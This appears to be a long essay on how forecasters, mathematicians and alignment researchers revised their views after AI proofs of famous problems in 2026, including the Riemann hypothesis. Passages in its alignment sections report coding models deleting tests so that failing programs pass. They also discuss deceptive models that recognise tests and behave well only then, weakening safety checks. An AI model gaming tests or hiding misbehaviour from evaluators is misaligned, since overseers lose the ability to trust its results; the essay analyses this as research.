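The first forecast was good. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, each solving a known open problem. The second forecast now looks far too slow, but Tao offered it as a loose remark about how the profession might change, not as a median date. He may have been thinking of the work a paper requires beyond solving the problem, such as choosing a worthwhile question and explaining the answer.

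Tao also expected the most famous problems to remain unsolved, because dozens of people had already tried the standard methods on them. That reasoning is sensible for a machine that tries standard methods quickly, but his prediction failed for the Navier–Stokes equations within about a year and for the Riemann hypothesis soon afterwards.

Kevin Buzzard asked whether any AI had ever told mathematicians something interesting that they didn't already know, and replied that "the answer is no." He said the interesting moment in chess came when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and that mathematics hadn't had one. This was a defensible description of 2025, but the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 was such a moment.

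The mathematician Kit Yates, who had reported Buzzard's remarks for Live Science a year earlier, suggested in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37". Move 37 was the move with which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo astonished Go experts in 2016.

### Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

Forecasters on Metaculus had been moving their dates for a proof earlier all year.

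| Date of forecast | Median date for a proof |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | December 2059 |
| July 2026 | 2040s |
| Just before 20 November 2026 | About 2035 |

The first figure comes from only 21 forecasters, on the page for isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). The later two come from Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and may belong to a different version of the question. Taken at face value, the figures show the expected wait falling over twelve months from 34 years to about nine, by which time the true wait was a matter of days.

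Mowshowitz warns against taking the figures at face value, because many people enter a forecast once and never update it. Using a median makes this worse. Suppose 21 people have all entered 2059, and each week a different person changes their forecast to 2030. The published median stays at 2059 for ten weeks and drops to 2030 in the eleventh. A reader would think the group had held its view for ten weeks and then suddenly changed it, although people were revising at a steady rate.

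A related Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), asks when an AI will settle a Millennium Prize Problem on its own and a peer-reviewed journal will publish the result. The median forecast surprisingly moved later, from June 2035 in late 2025, with 20 forecasters, to December 2035 around June 2026, with 17. With so few forecasters, three departures could easily move the median by six months, so the change does not show that people considered the Erdős disproof and became more doubtful.

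Stale entries can't explain the whole error, though. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035 but much later than 2026. Other informed people were just as wrong. LEAP's experts, for example, had given a median chance of 20% that AI would solve or help solve any Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Häggström had called 6 October arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics, and six weeks later he described the Riemann proof as a huge surprise.

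By then forecasters had a strong clue. The Riemann Hypothesis is that certain zeros, all known to lie in a strip of width 1, are on the strip's centre line. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that AI had already shown that none of them is more than 3/8 from that line. Nobody had previously narrowed the strip by any fixed amount. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general hypothesis. Forecasters who still gave 2035 in November had six weeks to use this evidence, which was not available to those who gave a late date in July, or in August after Claude had tried and failed.

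At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. He gave no probability, so he can claim only to have widened the range of dates he considered possible, but that was the right thing to do.

Claude made one of the worst forecasts. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which it gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. At a constant rate of 0.05% every 40 days, the median date for a proof would be about 150 years away. Even the slow human forecast, Metaculus's date of 2035, implies a little under 1% every 40 days, which is above Claude's 0.5% limit.

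When Claude reviewed the forecast afterwards, it concluded that its biggest error was not asking why someone had posed the question. People seldom ask about the Riemann hypothesis and a period of 40 days for no reason. If such a question is 100 times as likely when a proof has just appeared as when it hasn't, a probability of 0.05% should rise to about 5%. This clue would be worth much less in a forecasting test, where someone writes hundreds of questions from a template. A forecaster should therefore find out where a question came from before deciding how much weight to give the fact that it was asked.

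### The market on P versus NP

With the Riemann hypothesis settled, attention moved to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most specialists think the answer is no (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

Before the Riemann announcement, traders on a real-money prediction market gave about a 5% chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028. Within a week they gave it more than 50%. That multiplies the odds by at least 19, which could be reasonable. Suppose a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 had a 20% chance if P versus NP will be settled before 2028, and a 1% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio would then be 20.

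Mowshowitz nevertheless calls the move an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% had been too low. He has no firm opinion on the new price for 2028, but he disagrees more clearly with the prices for other dates. He thinks traders were wrong to put the chance of a verified answer in the 37 days left in 2026 as high as 16%, and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low.

The prices are hard to reconcile. A 16% chance every 37 days would make a solution before 2028 about 85% likely, well above what traders were paying. Traders must have thought a solution much more likely in the next five weeks than in an average five weeks of 2027. That makes sense if they suspected that a laboratory had an unannounced proof, as Claude should have suspected about the Riemann hypothesis. Otherwise the price for 2026 was too high. Mowshowitz hadn't known the market existed, so it may also have been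 small enough for a few excited buyers to move the price.

Specialists in the subject also disagree. On the day of the Riemann proof, Aaronson called P versus NP the "Final Boss" of mathematics and wondered how much longer it would last. Five days later, after a run of AI results in theoretical computer science, he wrote on his blog that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP wasn't far off. He thought one result of that week, on proofs that use quantum computers, would have been among the best of 2025, yet he had almost forgotten it within days.

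Lance Fortnow, who also works on the theory of computation, hasn't changed his view. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), he says he believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. He stands by an old prediction that he won't see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

Aaronson reasons from the speed of AI progress across the field, and Fortnow from the difficulty of this one problem. The Riemann proof offers some support for both. It shows that a problem's reputation is a poor guide to how long it will stay unsolved. But Alpöge says that the argument descends from one that had already settled a simpler version of the hypothesis, and that he guided Claude to the right setting before it pulled ahead of him. If AI still needs a starting point like that, Fortnow is right to ask for one. However, his prediction covers machines as well as people,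 so AI's progress in 2026 should have made him at least a little less sure of it, unless he had already expected machines to improve this fast.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

Some critics accepted that the computer check was sound but questioned whether the result counted as a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proof is special because anyone with the training can, in principle, go through one and see for themselves that the theorem is true, even though mathematicians trust one another a good deal in practice. For that, the argument has to be intelligible, and mathematicians have to be able to share its ideas. On this view, 17 million lines of code that no human has read don't serve the purpose of a proof.

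This could be a case of moving the goalposts, especially since the article's introduction advertises a "radical new definition" of proof. But the concern is old. After Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer in 1976, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof nobody could survey changed what the word meant. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, April 2026) opens with the mathematician William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", and that theorems by themselves are not enough. At the start of 2024, Yang-Hui He and a colleague published the Birch Test for discoveries by AI, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. It requires a discovery to be automatic, interpretable and interesting enough for other mathematicians to work on, though it covers only conjectures, not proofs.

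Mathematicians valued understanding long before November 2026, so critics who say that the Riemann proof has so far supplied little of it aren't changing the standard. McBurnett reports that Buzzard, who has no objection to computer-checked proof, said much the same: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Making understanding part of the definition of proof would go further. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that many people regard formal proof as the ideal, and suggest that the large number of AI proofs may lead mathematicians to articulate a new ideal. A critic who had said that AI would never prove the Riemann hypothesis couldn't use that new ideal to claim the prediction was right.

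A rival proof of the same hypothesis shows the problem with treating a proof as justified because people can understand it. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page manuscript without AI, and people could read its argument, but it was wrong. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed and one step that amounted to assuming the hypothesis. Aaronson adds that, as of 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean check, while several without one had failed.

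The complaint that nobody understands the proof may not last long either. Within days, a group at Anthropic used Claude to shorten it by a factor of about 58, to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed several AI models to write a 265-page explanation and then a 45-page outline of the shorter version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State produced a readable 73-page account that identifies the steps readers must still take on trust. If number theorists come to understand the argument from documents like these, De Toffoli and Duede will have to decide whether the triumph is still empty if AI also wrote much of the explanation.

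### An abundance of proofs

Before the Riemann proof appeared, Tao had already argued for putting understanding first. In his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in summer 2026, which McBurnett quotes, he said that proofs had been scarce but were becoming abundant. He argued that mathematicians should therefore give less credit for being first to prove something, and more for checking results, explaining them and finding each theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". In an interview about a month before Alpöge's announcement, he said that the field was entering an industrial era and would lose something in the process.

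Tao now takes it for granted that machines will supply proofs in bulk, and asks what mathematicians should do about it. This is a large change from 2024, when he didn't expect AI to do unassisted research within three or four years. He uses his new emphasis on explaining proofs to argue for changing how the profession rewards its members, not to play down what AI has done, which would make the emphasis suspicious. His view can also be tested, because he calls AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed". If models soon explain proofs as well as they find them, this part of the work won't stay with people for long.

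In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's release of 6 October, so they were reacting to the summer's results and perhaps to Navier–Stokes, but not to the hundreds of October proofs or the Riemann hypothesis, which came later.

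The survey relies on people's memory of what they used to expect. It also doesn't measure what they think AI can do, because someone may expect to leave because of funding or a shortage of jobs. But people choosing a career have a strong reason to forecast accurately, and most of those surveyed had begun to revise their forecasts while Metaculus still predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would not be resolved for many years.

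## What alignment researchers concluded from language models

Alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. After a capability jump, they have to reconsider how soon powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The danger can look greater because there is less time to prepare, or smaller if the new systems are easier to direct than researchers had imagined.

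### Risk estimates in surveys

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will someday exist, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Grace and colleagues report the same median probability for the worst outcome in every wave, even though the expected date of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

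| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Wanted AI safety research to have higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median stayed at 5%, but the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% a year later. That drop is too large to be chance in samples of 559 and 2,704. If another 3% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance in 2022, the median that year would have been 10%, and it would have appeared to halve a year later. But respondents also gave slightly less probability to extremely good outcomes on average, so they were moving towards moderate outcomes rather than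 becoming more optimistic.

Researchers changed their forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and their views of its danger at different times. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date hardly moved, but the median chance given to an extremely good outcome halved, and many more researchers wanted society to prioritize safety research more. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date moved a long way, while the answers to those two questions barely changed.

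Researchers may have thought about danger in 2023 and still kept their estimate at 5%. The question assumes that HLMI arrives, so someone can expect it thirteen years sooner without contradicting that estimate. Having less time to prepare is a reason to raise the estimate, and ChatGPT's generally helpful behaviour may have been a reason to lower it. The survey can't show whether respondents weighed these reasons against each other or never considered them.

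LEAP's panel associates faster AI progress with greater danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. Forecasters on both sides said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

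Even so, these answers imply fairly small revisions after most capability jumps. If an expert holds both medians and treats the two scenarios as the only possibilities, a jump that doubles their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40% should raise their overall risk estimate from 3.6% to 5.2%, an increase of about 44%.

People who work on AI risk give much higher numbers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 people due to attend a 2026 meeting on existential risk (x-risk). Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the median year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033.

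The 5%, 10% and 25% are answers to different questions. An AI takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive counts as disempowerment, but not as a catastrophe under LEAP's definition. Someone who thinks a takeover has a 30% chance of happening, and a 50% chance of killing a tenth of humanity if it does, could answer 30% in one survey and 15% in the other. The AI Impacts question also has no deadline.

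The groups also differ in who joins them. A comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. People who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. This selection alone would make the 25% high, even if every attendee had reasoned well. Forecasting skill does not show which group to trust either, because forecasters' accuracy in the 2022 tournament showed no link to their risk estimates.

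### GPT-4 and human values

The most detailed argument about how language models should have changed researchers' beliefs concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Its researchers often illustrated the danger of AI with stories about wishes. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a person whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the genie throws her out of the building.

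In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should lead MIRI's researchers to think alignment somewhat easier than they had before. An instruction can fail because it doesn't capture what the person wants, or because whoever receives it doesn't want to carry it out. Barnett said that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard. GPT-4 had made the first, which MIRI called value specification, look much easier, because it gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what users meant. Barnett suggested that a programmer could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as the explicit measure of value that had seemed so hard to write down.

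It mattered to Barnett that GPT-4 would state its judgments openly, because a machine that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment was now easy, and he said repeatedly that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

In the discussion below Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. The hard part, he said, was making it want what humans value, which takes more than knowing what they value. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early, and said this had changed some of their models of AI. But he didn't think MIRI had ever considered building a program that reports human values to be an important part of the problem.

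That comparison is a little unfair to Barnett, because an AI could consult a built-in model at every step, whereas a stranger on the phone would know nothing about the situation. But it does show that his argument lacked a way to turn GPT-4's judgments into a powerful system's goals. When Bensinger asked for concrete ways good language models would help with alignment, someone suggested making AI systems reason in ordinary text. People could then read some of a model's reasoning even if nobody knew how to give it the right goals.

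### What the earlier texts said

Barnett and his critics both appealed to what MIRI had written before language models, and these texts give each side some support.

*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues against a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested that simple machines learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that engineers then build what those machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. GPT-4 can easily tell a picture of a smile from a happy person, so Hibbard was right to expect accurate recognition. But the essay is about what happens when a learned category becomes the goal of a very powerful AI, and GPT-4 was not a test of that.

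In a 2016 paper, MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", as Barnett points out. Soares replied by quoting the paper's abstract, which says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. In a 2017 talk, Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it only to fill a cauldron. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out most of what Mickey cared about. He then said the critical work was both learning what people value and correctly connecting the result to the part of the system that acts.

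MIRI's 2017 technical agenda is the fairest single test because it covers both problems within a few paragraphs. It says that writing out people's full intentions in machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks. It also says that a machine could learn those intentions from examples, as it learns to recognise cats, but that understanding the intended goals isn't enough to make a system pursue them.

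Yudkowsky and Bensinger are right that MIRI predicted AI would understand human values and doubted that it would be motivated to act on them. Barnett is right that MIRI also listed specifying those values as a serious difficulty. MIRI's most important mistake was probably to expect that machines would understand human values only once they were too powerful to correct, when that understanding would come too late to be of use. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The person who made it allowed a few decades between the two, so it may still prove true. But researchers have already had several years to work with models that understand English without having that kind of control.

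GPT-4's behaviour should have made MIRI's researchers at least slightly less worried about alignment. As one commenter pointed out, they would surely have become more worried if GPT-4 had lacked common sense, so the martingale property requires them to become less worried because it has common sense. The change could still be small. Suppose someone is 90% sure that alignment is extremely hard, and thinks a system as helpful as GPT-4 had a 60% chance of appearing by 2023 if alignment is extremely hard and a 90% chance if it isn't. GPT-4 should then lower their confidence that alignment is extremely hard from 90% to 86%.

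The 60% is high because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on people's ratings of its answers. A model that wants approval and one that wants to help will usually write the same reply, so evidence about motivation has to come from situations where they would act differently. One participant thought that current models care about people's preferences, but not robustly, and would change their mind if models could resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) without extra filters. Soares also gave a test, which he thought measured the relevant ability only loosely. He didn't expect the next models, if trained only on pre-1990 text, to come up with MIRI-style proposals for what a superintelligence should do.

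Neither side persuaded the other. A year later, Barnett still held his view but regretted wording it carelessly, because readers had misinterpreted it in a predictable way. A reader who reviewed the post then thought that alignment researchers in general had changed their minds between about 2007 and 2023, and that some had forgotten doing so. The old texts are public, though, and show that MIRI's position was broader than either side's summary.

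In "If AIs are trained on human data", on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human concepts might become mixed up with whatever drives an AI. They argue that this still wouldn't make a superintelligence behave well, because "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target".

### Gradual or sudden progress

Yudkowsky has also argued for years with Paul Christiano about takeoff, the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far surpasses them. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, in which the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one. Yudkowsky thought AI could become overwhelmingly powerful without such warning. If he is right, researchers may get little chance to learn from systems that are dangerous but still controllable.

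In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on that would resolve before it was too late to matter. They found only one, about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem in any contest over the same period. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

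Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. Both revisions imply a likelihood ratio of 2 or slightly more. Few others in this history stated their planned revisions so clearly.

AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet. Both had thought a gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. A reader who had trusted them equally could now give Yudkowsky's view twice the weight of Christiano's. Christiano had suggested this update himself, but agreed with a critic that it was too large. Each man had spent only a few hours on the question, so the result is better evidence about their guesses than about their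 theories.

The bet had little to do with takeoff. Christiano pointed out beforehand that few people were working on automated proof and that there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there wouldn't contradict his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields. When the bet resolved, one reader admitted losing track of the theories behind it. The gold medal may not have been much of a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

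Christiano may have revised his view roughly as he said he would. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which reviews a list of dangers Yudkowsky published in 2022, reported that Christiano now gave a gradual takeoff only a 40% chance. The commenter had spoken to him a few days earlier, but the report is second-hand, and a takeoff that isn't gradual by Christiano's definition could still be less sudden than Yudkowsky imagines. The commenter still thought Christiano's predictions had been somewhat better than Yudkowsky's overall.

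Another participant in that discussion had long found it completely implausible that a program would improve itself to a level far beyond anything else within days or months, and said that deferring to MIRI's writings would have led to bad predictions. Someone else replied that Yudkowsky was openly undecided about the speed in a 2008 paper. So far, AI companies have earned tens of billions of dollars a year from systems that are far from able to do everything, which looks more like Christiano's picture. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a response to a 2023 interview, interprets Yudkowsky as believing that the methods behind ChatGPT are too unreliable for such commercial success. Yudkowsky could answer that the success came only after companies added far more reinforcement learning.

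### Good behaviour in new situations

The argument about motivation is now about whether training that makes a model behave well in one situation also works in others, which experiments can test. Anthropic has published evidence on both sides.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone on a dilemma is very different from facing one. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

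Barnett's supporters can argue that a model that has learned reasons for acting well will apply them in unfamiliar cases. Yudkowsky's supporters can argue that the most obvious method improved the score without improving the model's wider behaviour, as they feared. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

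Lindsey's statement is compatible with the May experiments, since a few methods can work well while most don't. The statement matters more for judging how safe current models are, because it describes Anthropic's general experience rather than its best results on one test, while the May paper matters more for judging whether the problem can be solved. Anyone who cites only one of them is probably choosing evidence to fit a view they already hold.

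People also disagree about what simpler behaviour shows. Earlier coding models sometimes got a failing program to pass by deleting its tests, and newer ones do this less often. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* took this as a sign that developers can make models aim for real rather than apparent success. Another replied that the best models still often aim for apparent success, and that nobody can yet reliably determine or choose a model's preferences.

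A capability jump makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret as evidence of alignment. Suppose an aligned model behaves well in 99% of tests, and a deceptive model, which often fails to detect that it is being tested, does so in 60%. Each good result favours alignment by a factor of 1.65. If a more capable deceptive model behaves well in 98% of tests, the factor falls to 1.01, and good results provide almost no evidence of alignment. One participant in the 2026 discussion made this point about Anthropic's own checks, which depend partly on models being unable to hide their misbehaviour. Researchers should place less weight on a model's good behaviour as its abilities grow, unless they find tests that it can't recognise.

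### Yudkowsky on the Riemann proof

Yudkowsky treated the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 as a warning. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he said people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as the sign of dangerously advanced AI. With earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI solved just happened to be easy for it. He expected the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compared the announcement to a company saying it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

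His argument is strongest where a computer can check the answer, which is only partly true of AI research. In Epoch AI's experiment, models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, which is impossible with a proof in Lean. A laboratory can test whether a new training method works, but this takes far more computing power than checking a proof, and the answer is less certain.

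The proof is also stronger evidence about AI's abilities than about its goals. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once suggested that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis and did not try to take over resources. An optimist can count this as evidence against the old picture of an AI that pursues its goal whatever the harm, though Minsky had a far more powerful machine in mind.

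The LEAP and AI Impacts risk estimates all predate the proof, so they can't show whether it changed researchers' views of the danger.

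## Practices for alignment research

Nobody has run a controlled trial of practices for improving belief revision among alignment researchers. The evidence for the practices below comes from geopolitical forecasters, people who bet, and a few AI experiments, and some of it is thin. Many alignment experiments give results within weeks, so researchers can check their predictions sooner and more often than people debating the date of AGI can.

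### Predictions written before the experiment

Before running an experiment, a researcher can write down how probable each result is under each hypothesis. This fixes the likelihoods before anyone has a motive to adjust them.

Even specialists are bad at predicting which research ideas will work, which is easy to forget once the results are known. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), experts in natural language processing compared pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance.

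For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve coauthors recorded their expectations before giving agents two unpublished research questions. Two gave at most a 10% chance that an agent would write a paper the original researchers would accept, nine gave between 20% and 60%, and one gave 95%. The original researchers rejected both papers. A rejection is 18 times as probable under a 10% forecast as under a 95% forecast, so even this small experiment gives some evidence about whose picture of AI agents to trust.

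Experiments on language models need an extra precaution, because a researcher can try many prompts and report only the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the prompts, settings and statistical tests, then running the decisive experiment on a model created afterwards. Researchers would have to define which future models qualify, precisely enough for an outsider to decide. The method suits general claims about language models better than it suits alignment research, because a company may have trained the next model differently, and a failure to replicate could then reflect a real change in behaviour.

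Registration also fails if nobody enforces it. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a project that committed its predictions to a public code repository before each pilot. The project had a script to enforce this, but later found no evidence that the script had ever run. Registration doesn't make anyone publish a failed experiment either. Registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before there are any results, are meant to address this. A workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried them in 2020.

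### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether alignment training generalises. The "broad" hypothesis is that training a model to give people good advice on ethical dilemmas also makes it behave better when it works alone as an agent. The "narrow" hypothesis is that the training helps only in situations like the ones it covered. She assigns the broad hypothesis a probability of 30%.

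She plans to train a model on advice and then test it on agent tasks that a colleague has written and she hasn't seen. The result she is looking for is a fall in misbehaviour of at least half. She writes down a 70% chance of this if "broad" is true and 10% if "narrow" is true. If it happens:

odds on "broad" = (30/70) × (70/10) = 3

Her probability should rise to 75%. If misbehaviour doesn't fall by half, the likelihood ratio is 30/90, and her probability should drop to 12.5%.

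So far she has assumed that the test works. But the model might recognise that it is being tested, or the tasks might resemble the training data more than her colleague realised. Suppose a flawed test shows the fall 90% of the time whichever hypothesis is true. If the chance of a flaw is a, then:

P(fall if "broad") = 0.7(1 − a) + 0.9a

P(fall if "narrow") = 0.1(1 − a) + 0.9a

| Chance that the test is flawed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "broad" after the fall |
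|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 75% |
| 10% | 4 | 63% |
| 30% | 2.2 | 49% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 41% |

A 10% chance of a flaw is enough to cut the likelihood ratio from 7 to 4. If "narrow" is true, a sound test is so unlikely to show the fall that the small chance of a flaw accounts for half the probability of seeing it. The result should also make her more suspicious of the test. If she had put the chance of a flaw at 30% before seeing the result, she should now put it at 58%.

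Models trained to write insecure code sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports misbehaviour rates of 6% on 48 questions registered in advance and 20% on others, and suggests that the difference comes from how the questions were selected. The effect appeared on both sets, but anyone who saw only the second set of results would have thought it more than three times as common.

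The remedy is to run a second test that doesn't share the first one's possible flaw, which is a much better use of her time than arguing about whether that flaw was real. Suppose she allowed for a 30% chance that the first test was flawed, and her confidence in the hypothesis is now 49%. If a sound second test with the same likelihoods also shows the fall, her confidence should rise to 87%. If it doesn't, her confidence should drop to 24%.

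Her likelihoods are still guesses. If the 10% should have been 25%, the ratio is under 3 even with a perfect test. She also left out the possibility that some training methods generalise and most don't, which is roughly what Anthropic's published results suggest. But a colleague can see from the calculation exactly which number to dispute.

### Trends and base rates

A good way to start forecasting the pace of AI is to extend the recent trend, write down what it implies, and give a reason for any departure from it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he did this for driverless cars, which provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. He thought the share was doubling every year, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He then did what forecasters call a pre-mortem,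 in which he imagined having been wrong in each direction and asked what would have caused it, such as an accident that turned regulators against the cars.

In the 2022 tournament, a simple trend algorithm beat the individual forecasters. A bet from the same year also suggests that past trends can predict progress better than individual judgment. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI would not reach any of several milestones by 2026, and Barnett conceded in 2023. On *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market's page about the bet, one of the two admits he hadn't noticed that past trends implied they would lose unless progress slowed a great deal.

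Trend extrapolation can't produce a forecast when there is no trend, as with MATH in 2021, and it produces conflicting forecasts when there are several. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows elevenfold in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. Forecasters who each claim to be extending "the trend" can therefore disagree by a factor of six.

Forecasters can just as easily choose the wrong base rate. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. AI enthusiasm looked to him like mass hysteria.

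### Bets with fixed terms

After ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, Caplan bet Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Under the terms, Caplan would do the grading, an A− would count as an A, the AI would have one attempt at each exam, and Barnett could appeal to another economist. Barnett paid in advance.

GPT-4 came out less than two months later and scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, an A and the fourth-highest mark. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam in 2029 had an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As in six exams would be 7/64, which implies he had thought he was about 89% likely to win the bet. He now put his chance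 at 10% to 15%. This revision multiplied the odds of Barnett winning by around 50, making it one of the largest by any named person in this history.

When GPT-4 got an A on his midterm, Caplan first suspected that its training data included his blog post with the answers. Friends assured him that it didn't, but he checked anyway by giving GPT-4 the exam for a new course, which had no earlier exams. It got the top mark. "This is the real deal," he wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). He didn't concede his bet with Barnett, because he might still win by luck. Barnett, who had graded the first exam himself, agreed that the bet wasn't over, and wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he wasn't yet sure current AI could win it.

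The bet seems to have helped because Caplan had named a standard he couldn't easily reinterpret and had thought about the matter enough to say which grades he expected and when. But he has been betting in public for many years and is proud of his record, so his behaviour is weak evidence of how a typical researcher would react to losing.

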